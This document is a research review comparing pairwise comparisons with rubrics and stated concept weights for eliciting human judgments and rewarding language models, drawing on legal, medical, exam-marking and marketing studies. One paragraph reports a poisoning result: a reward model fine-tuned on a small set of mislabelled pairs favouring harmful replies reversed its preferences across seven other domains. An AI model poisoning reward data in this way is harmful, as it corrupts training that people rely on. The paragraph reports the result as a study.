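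Fifteen people reached the final choice. The researchers drew both models as graphs, hid which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own answers. Ten chose the model trained on comparisons, and five chose the model based on their explicit scores.

Many of the ten had built the chosen model last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others felt it balanced the features with more nuance, or preferred its smooth lines to their own scores, which often rose in steps. Four of the five who kept their explicit scores said those scores better weighed what mattered and ignored what didn't. The model trained on comparisons had sometimes learned a rule they rejected, such as giving steadily more weight to larger organisations.

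Fourteen people also answered 50 new comparisons on which both models could be tested. The model trained on comparisons predicted 83% of the answers on average, and the explicit scores predicted 78%. For two of them, though, the explicit scores did far better (80% against 56%, and 88% against 68%).

None of this proves that comparisons are the better method. A split of ten to five could easily happen by chance. The test asked the same kind of question used to train one of the models, and most people had updated that model after writing their scores. The two methods also influenced each other, because people wrote their scores after thinking through dozens of comparisons.

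The influence of concept questions on people's verdicts may be the most useful finding. One volunteer had favoured small organisations in some comparisons and large ones in others, and decided only when writing the scores that size shouldn't matter. They then used the new comparisons to check whether this principle held up.

The two questions also drew attention to different factors. One staff member thought about travel time when comparing recipients, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, but gave more weight to income and poverty when she wrote scores. She chose the model trained on comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A participant from a recipient organisation chose his explicit scores, even though they predicted only 76% of his answers and his trained model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should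 follow from principles and not from case-by-case decisions, and he took the lower accuracy to mean that his verdicts had departed from his principles.

### Can people report their own reasons?

His choice makes sense if he knows his principles, but people may be wrong about why they judge as they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a famous review of psychological experiments, argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

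In one experiment, people took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to a second round. Some were given a good reason for continuing and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned faster the second time and their skin reacted less, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks didn't hurt much. Yet they didn't report significantly less pain. In another experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had chosen to, and their opinion moved towards the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion and seemed unaware that it had changed.

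Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to be right when the true cause is noticeable and seems plausible. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect accidental influences from stated reasons. If a patient prefers a reply because it is long, length will probably not seem a good reason for trusting medical advice, so the patient will say that the reply was more accurate. A feature query would then strengthen the learner's belief in the wrong feature.

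Psychologists who disputed the argument objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's later experiments found clear evidence that people had access to them. According to *Introspection illusion*, an encyclopedia article on the debate, a review ten years later argued that unambiguous tests are hard to devise, and Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims went too far.

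*Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) argues that people can report reliably on what they are attending to, but become unreliable when they have to infer a process they never attended to. On this account, it makes sense to ask people for the deciding feature straight after a comparison, while they still have the options in view, but it is much riskier to ask them to summarise the weights behind a hundred past choices.

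A recent study of food choices seems to support the pessimists. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between two foods that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that a model of their choices weighted most heavily. Picking at random would match 11% of the time. However, 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, so the model may often have picked the wrong top attribute, and some of the people who didn't match it may have known which attribute mattered most to them.

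### Who should get the kidney?

The same difficulty affects any study that checks people's stated reasons against their choices, because the choices may be unreliable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how unreliable they are by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeating some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in such things as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them.

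People hardly ever changed their minds when nearly everyone favoured the same patient. On pairs that divided the participants, they departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. The highest possible rate is 50%, because the usual answer is by definition the one a person gives most often. Few of the changes were misclicks. In the larger of the two studies, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

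People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will still be wrong 14% of the time. Two of the person's answers to the same question will match only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. On hard cases, a verdict computed from concept answers could therefore differ from the person's direct verdict a fifth of the time and still match their usual view more often than the direct verdict does.

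*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar rates. It followed 404 people through three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Those who completed all five sessions then scored how much each of eight features had influenced them, and the researchers compared these scores with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

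The people who chose most consistently gave the features scores that were furthest from the weights fitted to their choices. Keswani and colleagues think this is because these people relied on very few features but reported that more of them mattered. The difference between groups was barely significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. If the explanation is right, a model built from the scores would give weight to features that hardly affect these people's verdicts.

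Some of those people may have been describing how people ought to decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public and found that they often confused how they had chosen with the policy they would recommend. Many said that giving each feature a weight came closest to their own method, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much.

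In the interviews, participants also combined features in ways that a simple weighted sum can't reproduce. Half of them used thresholds or similar rules. One considered only whether a patient had children, not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. A model that adds a point for each child would favour a parent of three over a parent of one by two points, but this participant sees no difference between them. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. Even if both participants answered every question about the features correctly, a weighted sum would still get their verdicts wrong.

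Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then considered them when comparing patients "even though I said that shouldn't matter". On reflection, this person saw working hours as a sign of quality of life. They had earlier rejected working hours as a measure of a patient's worth, and hadn't yet thought of them as a measure of health. A form that collected only the concept answer would have missed this, and collecting only the choice would have made it look as if the person values productivity.

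### Values that no single case can show

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that some values apply only to a decision rule as a whole. Comparing concept answers with the verdict on a single case may miss these values. Suppose someone always gives the kidney to the patient who will gain more years of life, but also wants older people to receive a reasonable share of all kidneys. Each choice may look right to them on its own. But a system that learns from those choices could give almost every kidney to the young, and the same person would object.

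For such a person, whether an older patient should get this kidney depends on who gets the others, and a comparison of two patients doesn't include that information. Flanigan and Si show that for the values that depend most strongly on the whole rule, comparisons of single cases can't reveal that the person holds them. For some other values of this kind, the comparisons do contain evidence, but a learner that assumes each case stands alone will misread it. The person's answers may then look inconsistent when they follow a principle that the learner can't represent.

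They also question whether people always have a verdict to give. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill either a thousand strangers or the respondent's mother. Someone who believes in both saving as many people as possible and protecting their family may find no answer they can endorse. If forced to choose, they may pick arbitrarily, and the learner will record the choice as a preference. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people say they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

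They propose asking people directly about their priorities, in text and through structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret the comparisons. Researchers usually do the reverse, treating the verdicts as the truth and checking the stated concepts against them.

Another possibility is to keep the comparisons but change what people compare. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), people choose between overall results of a system for allocating hearts, without seeing individual patients. The results include the average years of life gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list without a transplant. People can also explain each choice in writing. Comparing overall results lets people directly express concern about deaths on the waiting list, which is difficult when they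 compare two patients. But someone who believes that a criminal record should never count against a patient could say so only in the written explanation.

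## Reliability and cost measured side by side

To find out which kind of question gives better answers for the time spent, researchers need to have the same people answer both kinds about the same work, and time them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks.

The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. They include rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for a court to ask potential jurors. Harvey's legal experts, who didn't take part in the study, had written a rubric for each task. The rubrics can be very specific. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang describes one that awards points for mentioning particular phrases from a witness's testimony.

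Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to every task at three levels of quality. Its instructions listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task they took on, lawyers saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so nobody judged the same task both ways. The researchers collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, and checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

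| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in which the intended better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

### From 67% to 0.908

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With only three levels and no ties, it can take just four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Swapping "excellent" and "good" therefore lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

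Each task's correlation also pools the answers of many lawyers. For comparisons, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the choices on a task, which included about 17 comparisons of each pair of levels. If errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time when each choice is right 66.9% of the time, but only 64% of the time when each is right 54.2% of the time. Pooling can widen a gap of 13 percentage points to 29. In the talk, Yang points out that even lawyers who were right 51% of the time would reach a perfect correlation if enough of them took part. The middle row of the table is a better guide to how reliable one lawyer's answer is.

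Averaging rubric scores from more lawyers helps only if the rubric measures the right thing. The average becomes more stable, but it may measure something other than what the researchers varied.

The study provides less evidence about agreement. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This probably understates how often they would agree about the same pair of answers, because Claude had written 50 answers for each level of each task and the lawyers usually saw different ones. In 206 cases, several lawyers scored the same answer with a rubric, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.442. Several lawyers compared the same pair of answers in only three cases, too few to calculate an equivalent figure for comparisons. The main result is therefore about validity, and it depends on whether the intended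 order of the levels was correct.

### Was the excellent answer better?

Yang and colleagues checked the order of the levels in two ways. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels, picking "excellent" over "good" 69 times out of 100 and "good" over "intermediate" 67 times. Other ways of producing the levels had given rates of up to 90%, but the researchers chose a less obvious difference so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy.

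GPT-5.4's check was itself a comparison of whole answers, which gave comparisons an advantage. If the researchers had made the worse answers by removing facts that the rubric asks for, the rubrics would probably have done much better.

Length is a more serious problem. The intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have beaten every method in the study. The lawyers didn't do that, since they chose the longer answer only about two times in three. Length may still have influenced them, or they may have valued the extra analysis that made the answers long.

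To investigate, 12 of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it. The excellent answer had won 70.3% of these pairs before, and now it won 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original result into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q. They assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

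before = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. If length were balanced, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.7% to 63.2%).

That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and longer answers may earn more rubric points too. The rewritten answers may have been better as well as longer, because Claude had more room to cover the issues. The experiment shows that much of the lawyers' success was associated with length, but not that they were wrong to prefer the longer answers.

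The results by experience also raise doubts about the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice picked the intended answer in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in 55.7%. With rubrics, the figures were 55.5% and 50.6%. Either the most senior lawyers judged less carefully or they had a different idea of good legal work, perhaps one that favours brevity. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) allows for the second possibility by collecting comparisons from several lawyers, on the assumption that experts can reasonably disagree. It also suggests that AI models could be ranked separately for each lawyer.

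### Points gained and points lost

Rubrics did badly in *JudgmentBench* partly because most criteria didn't distinguish excellent answers from intermediate ones. When compared one criterion at a time, excellent and intermediate answers earned the same number of points in 75.4% of cases. The excellent answer earned more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. The same model had written all the answers using the same passages from the legal documents, so they would tend to mention the same facts.

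In a sample of five rubrics with 84 criteria, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities that the researchers varied, but most of those criteria concerned completeness. A checklist like this can show that an answer mentions a contract's expiry date, but it may be little help in judging the answer's reasoning from that date.

When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it often put the levels in the wrong order. The table below gives its average scores.

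| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The better answers earned more points but also lost more. Without the deductions, excellent answers had a higher average than intermediate ones on 83% of the tasks, compared with 37% when deductions counted. These rubrics deduct points for invented facts and irrelevant material, and a longer answer has more room for both, so the deductions may have been deserved. If so, the answers that the researchers had labelled excellent had real faults. Deductions made much less difference to the lawyers' scores. Removing them raised the share of tasks on which excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones from 57% to 63%.

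Yang and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They add that real legal work is often strong in one respect and weak in another, and rubrics might do better on such work than on answers in which all six qualities rise together. When they tested mixed answers with GPT-5.4 as the judge, comparisons still recovered the order more often than rubrics did (58% to 45%), but no lawyers took part. The tasks cover only American litigation and business transactions, and other rubrics might do better.

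The project also had support from two companies. Snorkel AI, which supplies data labelled by experts, recruited and paid 40 of the lawyers, while the other 11 worked through their firms' pro bono programmes. Harvey provided the tasks and rubrics, and each company has an author on the paper. In the talk, given at Snorkel's office, Yang says the time savings strengthen the case for collecting preferences. That conclusion would seem to serve Snorkel's interests but not Harvey's, since Harvey's own rubrics did poorly. The data is public, so other researchers can test different rubrics on the same answers.

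### Six answers to break even

With three answers per task, both methods need three judgments. At the median speeds, that means about 14 minutes for rubric scores and 6 for comparisons. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. Scoring n answers takes 4.73 × n minutes, while comparing every pair takes 1.92 × n(n − 1)/2 minutes. These are equal when

(n − 1)/2 = 4.73/1.92, or n ≈ 5.9

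For six answers, the rubric takes 28.4 minutes and the 15 pairwise comparisons take 28.8. With more than six answers, rubric scoring is faster if the rubric already exists.

However, someone has to write the rubric first, and ranking doesn't require comparing every pair. Suppose an expert takes two hours to write the rubric, and it is enough for each answer to appear in ten comparisons. Each comparison involves two answers, so the total number of comparisons is five times the number of answers.

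| Answers to one task | Rubric scores (minutes) | Rubric scores plus writing | Every pair compared | Ten comparisons per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 134 | 6 | – |
| 6 | 28 | 148 | 29 | – |
| 20 | 95 | 215 | 365 | 192 |
| 50 | 237 | 357 | 2,352 | 480 |

Under these assumptions, the rubric becomes cheaper than ten comparisons per answer at about 25 answers. Harvey's rubrics each apply to one task, so every new task adds the cost of writing another rubric. A rubric that works for a whole class of tasks would spread that cost over many more answers.

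These times are rough. The lawyers averaged 4.8 minutes of recorded time per judgment across both methods, higher than either median, so a few slow judgments must have added a lot to the total. Comparisons may also have been unusually quick because each answer appeared in two of a lawyer's three pairs, so the lawyer had already seen both answers by the third comparison. Comparisons would take longer in a large collection where most involve unfamiliar answers.

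Comparisons were probably faster partly because the lawyers didn't read everything. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 460 words in 1.92 minutes, but in half the pairs one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have saved time by using shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer. Comparisons picked out the intended answer 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half. For rubric scores, the two halves were almost the same (54.4% and 53.7%).

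The time needed to get a reliable result also depends on how often each answer is right. If lawyers choose correctly 66.9% of the time, the majority answer from 13 comparisons will be right about 90% of the time, and 13 comparisons take 25 minutes. If the true figure is the 57% that Yang and colleagues estimate for answers of balanced length, reaching the same reliability takes about 83 comparisons, or more than two and a half hours.

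A language model can do the scoring instead. In the example above, people would then spend only the two hours it takes to write the rubric, which is less time than they would spend making ten comparisons per answer once there are 13 answers. A model could also write the rubric, although judges in *RubricBench* were much less accurate with model-written rubrics.

Models can also compare answers without a rubric. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order better this way. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the intended answer in 89.0% of comparisons but gave it the higher rubric score only 46.5% of the time. It did much better than the lawyers, but a program that counts words would have done better still. Before relying on a model's comparisons, an engineer would want to check them against human comparisons on pairs of similar length, which brings back some of the cost.

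### Agreement before and after filtering

Larger datasets from the chip company NVIDIA let us compare agreement on the two kinds of question. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators first rated each of two chatbot replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which reply was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). Three to five people judged most pairs.

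The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement on the original preferences was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. Dropping pairs with an average preference close to zero raised it further, to 0.878. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings had reached 0.791 after similar filtering.

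On filtered data, people agreed somewhat more about which reply was preferable than about how helpful each one was. But filtering affected agreement much more than the type of question did. The kappa of 0.878 comes from a dataset after the researchers removed much of the disagreement, so we shouldn't expect two new people judging a pair of replies to agree that closely.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a better idea of how much annotators agree when researchers keep disagreements in the data. It inferred each annotator's preferred reply in the original HelpSteer2 data by subtracting one overall score from the other, and found a kappa of 0.389, lower than the 0.489 for preferences that people stated directly. Subtraction may explain part of the gap, because the difference between two ratings contains the errors in both. In another dataset, where four people compared each pair, agreement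 was only 0.268.

NVIDIA's researchers also argue that comparisons detect smaller differences. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because annotators couldn't rate two replies as equal. The method keeps the three most similar answers, so random choices can look like a preference. If annotators see no difference and pick at random which reply is "slightly better", three people will all pick the same one 25% of the time. With four people, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always will.

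Helpfulness is also a poor test of concept questions, because rating it is nearly the same as judging the whole reply. The difference between two replies' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. Krichevsky and colleagues' question about false information was a better test, and the doctors in their study agreed on it far less than on the overall judgment.

The annotators also explained their preferences in writing. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 90.1% of the explanations mentioned factors close to the five rated attributes, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned whether a reply flattered or echoed the user. The researchers take this as a sign that their instructions kept annotators focused on substance. But the annotators had just rated those five attributes, so the words were fresh in their minds, and Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about stated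 reasons also apply.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset, contains preferences on more than 40,000 pairs, with a short reason for each. Annotator agreement after filtering was 0.890. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for coding questions, but they agreed about as closely (0.894 and 0.897) as annotators on general questions (0.896). The experts were judging harder material, so their expertise may still have helped.

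### Marking essays by comparing them

Exam researchers have argued about the same choice for much longer. Traditional examiners mark each essay against written criteria. In comparative judgment, examiners instead decide which of two essays is better, and a Bradley-Terry or similar model turns many such decisions into a score for each essay. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving each one a value.

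*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined 49 assessments to find how many comparisons reliable scores require. Reliability here means roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. Reaching 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Since each comparison covers two pieces, 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. Comparing every possible pair would take 4,950.

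At the speed of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, reaching the lower level through comparisons would take 10 to 13 minutes per piece of work, and reaching the higher one would take 25 to 36. Lawyers could have given each piece two or three rubric scores in the shorter time, or five to seven in the longer. Looking only at the median time for one judgment of each kind therefore understates how long comparisons take when the goal is a dependable score for every item.

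*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025), a larger analysis of 101 datasets from several disciplines, reached the more encouraging conclusion that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. But it also recommends requiring 0.8 on the most common measure of reliability, instead of the usual 0.7. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2021) examines that measure further because earlier research had found that it may overestimate reliability.

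High reliability alone doesn't show that comparisons are better than marking. In 2017 Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, tested the two directly, along with a method in which examiners put a batch of essays in order. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* explains that long answers test important skills but are harder to mark than short ones. *Rank ordering versus marking*, by Holmes, Black and Morin, gives the full results. Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload* reports that paired comparisons matched the predictive accuracy of having two examiners mark every essay and took significantly less time.

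No More Marking's *Comparative judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking* draws a stronger conclusion from the same study. It concludes that comparisons match one examiner's marks after four judgments per essay and two examiners' marks after five. No More Marking has an interest in that conclusion because it sells comparative judgment to schools. It also recommends at least ten judgments per essay. By its account, teachers can make these in about the time that marking takes, so schools would gain reliability but save little time.

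Marking performed much better relative to comparisons here than rubrics did in *JudgmentBench*. One likely reason is that essays by different students vary far more than answers by one model, which makes the differences easier to detect with a mark scheme. The rank correlation of 0.150 for the legal rubrics may mainly reflect how well rubrics detect small differences.

Some people in education are not convinced by comparative judgement. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, point out that its use has spread, even to important exams, despite relatively little research. *Judges views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* describes the reactions of 15 English examiners who each judged 100 pairs of essays and ranked eight sets of ten. They thought examiners and others would need reassurance that the methods were fair,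 valid and reliable. A list of lost comparisons also does little to explain a low mark to a student, whereas a marker using criteria can show which ones the essay failed to meet.

### Stated weights in marketing

Marketing researchers have made a similar comparison for products, with a different result. In conjoint analysis, they infer how much a customer cares about price or battery life from how the customer ranks whole products. In the self-explicated approach, they ask the customer directly how desirable each feature is and how much it matters.

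In 1997, V. Srinivasan and Chan Su Park tried to improve on direct questions by adding rankings. They studied how business students chose between jobs. Students first rated the features of a job and said how important each one was. They then evaluated whole job profiles built from the features that mattered most to them, and the researchers combined the two sets of answers. Although evaluating whole profiles took students extra time, the researchers were surprised to find that the combined method predicted choices no better than the direct questions alone. The direct questions did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

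Oded Netzer and Srinivasan improved the direct questions in 2011. People find it hard to rate a feature's importance on a scale, and they can easily rate everything as important. The new method asks them to rank the features by importance, then divide points between two features at a time. Someone who gives price 75 points and battery life 25 values price three times as much. If they also value battery life twice as much as weight, then price matters six times as much as weight. In principle, 13 such questions are enough to determine the relative importance of 14 features, and the method chooses which pairs to ask about as it goes.

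Netzer and Srinivasan tested this method on digital cameras with 12 features and laptops with 14. The method predicted people's choices between products significantly better than the older direct questions did, and also better than two established forms of conjoint analysis that adapt their questions to each person. This is strong evidence for concept questions, because a test on choices between whole products ought to favour the methods that learn from whole products.

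A laptop's price and weight are on the label, so researchers only need to learn what the customer wants and how much each feature matters. The lawyers with rubrics instead had to decide whether each legal answer met the criteria, for which Harvey's experts had already set the points. People may be good at saying how much accuracy matters but poor at recognising an accurate answer.

The improved method also relies on comparisons, but of features instead of products. Thurstone's observation may apply to both kinds of question. If so, some of the advantage of rankings comes from comparing two things, and has little to do with judging whole outcomes. *JudgmentBench* can't separate these explanations, because its lawyers compared whole answers but scored criteria one answer at a time. A third group that compared two answers on each criterion would help separate them, though such comparisons would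 probably be slow and frustrating, as they were with the mushrooms in Peng and colleagues' study.

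## What carries over to new cases and trained models

Most of the comparisons so far tested people or models on cases much like the ones they had already judged. A system in use will also have to handle cases that nobody has judged. Training creates more of these, because a language model trained to earn reward starts to write replies unlike any the raters saw.

Concepts might help with new cases because a learner can reuse them. Suppose a reward for medical replies gives correctness a weight of 3 and length a weight of 0.5, and a hospital wants to use the same chatbot on a device that shows only 40 words. An engineer can change the weight on length to −2 and keep the correctness feature. If rankings had produced a single unexplained score, the hospital would need new rankings. Features can also remain useful in new settings. Bobu and colleagues' robot learned a more accurate reward from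 feature traces than from demonstrations, even at positions far from the traces. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models classified birds against new backgrounds more accurately than an ordinary network did.

Whoever wrote the list of concepts had the old cases in mind. A list for adults with colds may not mention allergies, so a reply can get the top score while recommending a drug to someone who is allergic to it. A person comparing two replies might notice the allergy without a list. Even on familiar kinds of case, the classifiers that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on answers about features predicted new verdicts less accurately than classifiers trained on verdicts.

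Rankings can also carry over widely, sometimes with harmful results. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers further trained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs from one domain, with labels that favoured the harmful reply. The model's preferences then reversed in seven other domains. It probably already had something like a general concept of harm, which the new labels linked to high reward instead of low.

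### Alice and the unlocked building

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a learner has to get people's concepts right before it can learn their values, because what people do depends on how they understand a situation as well as on what they want. For example, if a pedestrian stands in a bike lane without realising what it is, an observer who assumes the pedestrian knows will conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

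The usual methods for inferring a reward from behaviour make the same assumption as that observer. Rane and colleagues instead infer two things together:

belief in (R, T) after seeing the path ∝ P(path | R, T) × prior belief in (R, T)

Here R is the reward and T is what the person believes each action leads to, which may be simpler than what actually happens.

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can get it from a bakery or a fast-food place. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she may not know that the building is unlocked. Suppose we watch her go for coffee three times. The first time, she can reach both places by street and goes to the bakery. The other two times, the bakery is in a courtyard and she goes to the fast-food place. Suppose also that she picks the place she prefers 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach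 both, and that we start with even odds on which place she prefers and on whether she knows the buildings are unlocked.

A learner that assumes she knows compares 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0024 (if she prefers the bakery) with 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.045 (if she prefers fast food), so it gives a 5% probability that she prefers the bakery. If she doesn't know, she has no choice on the last two walks. A learner that allows a 50% chance of this compares 0.5 × 0.0024 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.476 with 0.5 × 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.048, and gives the bakery 91%. In a new neighbourhood with both places on the street, the first learner would recommend fast food and the second would recommend the bakery.

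Rane and colleagues tested the idea in small mazes, where passable notches in solid blocks stood in for the unlocked buildings. In the case like Alice's, the learner that modelled only the reward was confidently wrong, while the one that modelled both reward and concepts was right. They then showed the same simulated walks to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew the notches were passable and which goal the walker preferred. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of people identified the right goal, compared with 70% in the hard one.

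The instructions told people that walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can reason this way once someone suggests it. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the learner that modelled both and at 0.76 with the other, but each figure comes from only four cases.

The paper also gives a bound on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

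loss ≤ γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between the two pictures)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The mismatch ranges from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 90 times the mismatch. Total reward can differ by at most 20 between any two policies, so the bound is uninformative once the mismatch exceeds 0.22. The bound allows for large losses but is not evidence that they are common.

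The learner knew the only possible misunderstanding in advance, but real settings have countless features, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. With many possible misunderstandings, a learner can explain almost any behaviour by pairing some value with some mistaken belief. Even in the simple example, the two courtyard walks alone would give the bakery a 35% probability, and more courtyard walks to the fast-food place would only bring the odds closer to even. Asking Alice whether she knew the building was open would help much more.

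"Prerequisite" may also be too strong a word. The successful learner had information about the unlocked buildings and allowed for the possibility that Alice lacked it, so the two didn't share the same picture of the town. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. That order makes sense for unlocked buildings, but less sense for concepts such as harm, whose definitions already involve value judgments.

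### Training on rubrics

The argument about Alice concerns a learner that watches people. Recent, more practical work on chatbots tests whether a language model improves when its reward comes from written criteria. In most of these studies a model wrote the criteria, so the results are better evidence about the form of the reward than about the benefit of asking people.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq. One essential criterion therefore requires an answer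 to use the formula, and another requires it to recommend the lower dose.

A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, generated 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In one, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion and a program calculated the weighted sum. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, which worked better overall. Compared with training on a mark out of ten without a rubric, this second method raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

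In a second experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | Score on the 1,000 new conversations |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
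| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by physicians and by a well-informed model worked about equally well. But the model had reference answers to draw on, so some of the expertise came from whoever wrote those. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether model-written rubrics are as informative as expert ones in professions where people disagree about the reference answers. In the table, a reference answer without a rubric improved the score almost as much as a rubric without a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference answer alone, but its lead was 0.3 points.

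HealthBench scores replies with rubrics, which favours a model trained on rubrics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the training carried over, because that test is scored only on whether the model picks the right option. The study didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on people's preferences, so it doesn't show whether rubrics work better than rankings.

The study also complicates the idea that concepts help because a learner can reuse them. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. Yet a criterion written for one question, such as requiring 150 mEq of bicarbonate, is useless for any other. Training on thousands of such narrow criteria shaped how the model answers, and this way of answering carried over to new questions.

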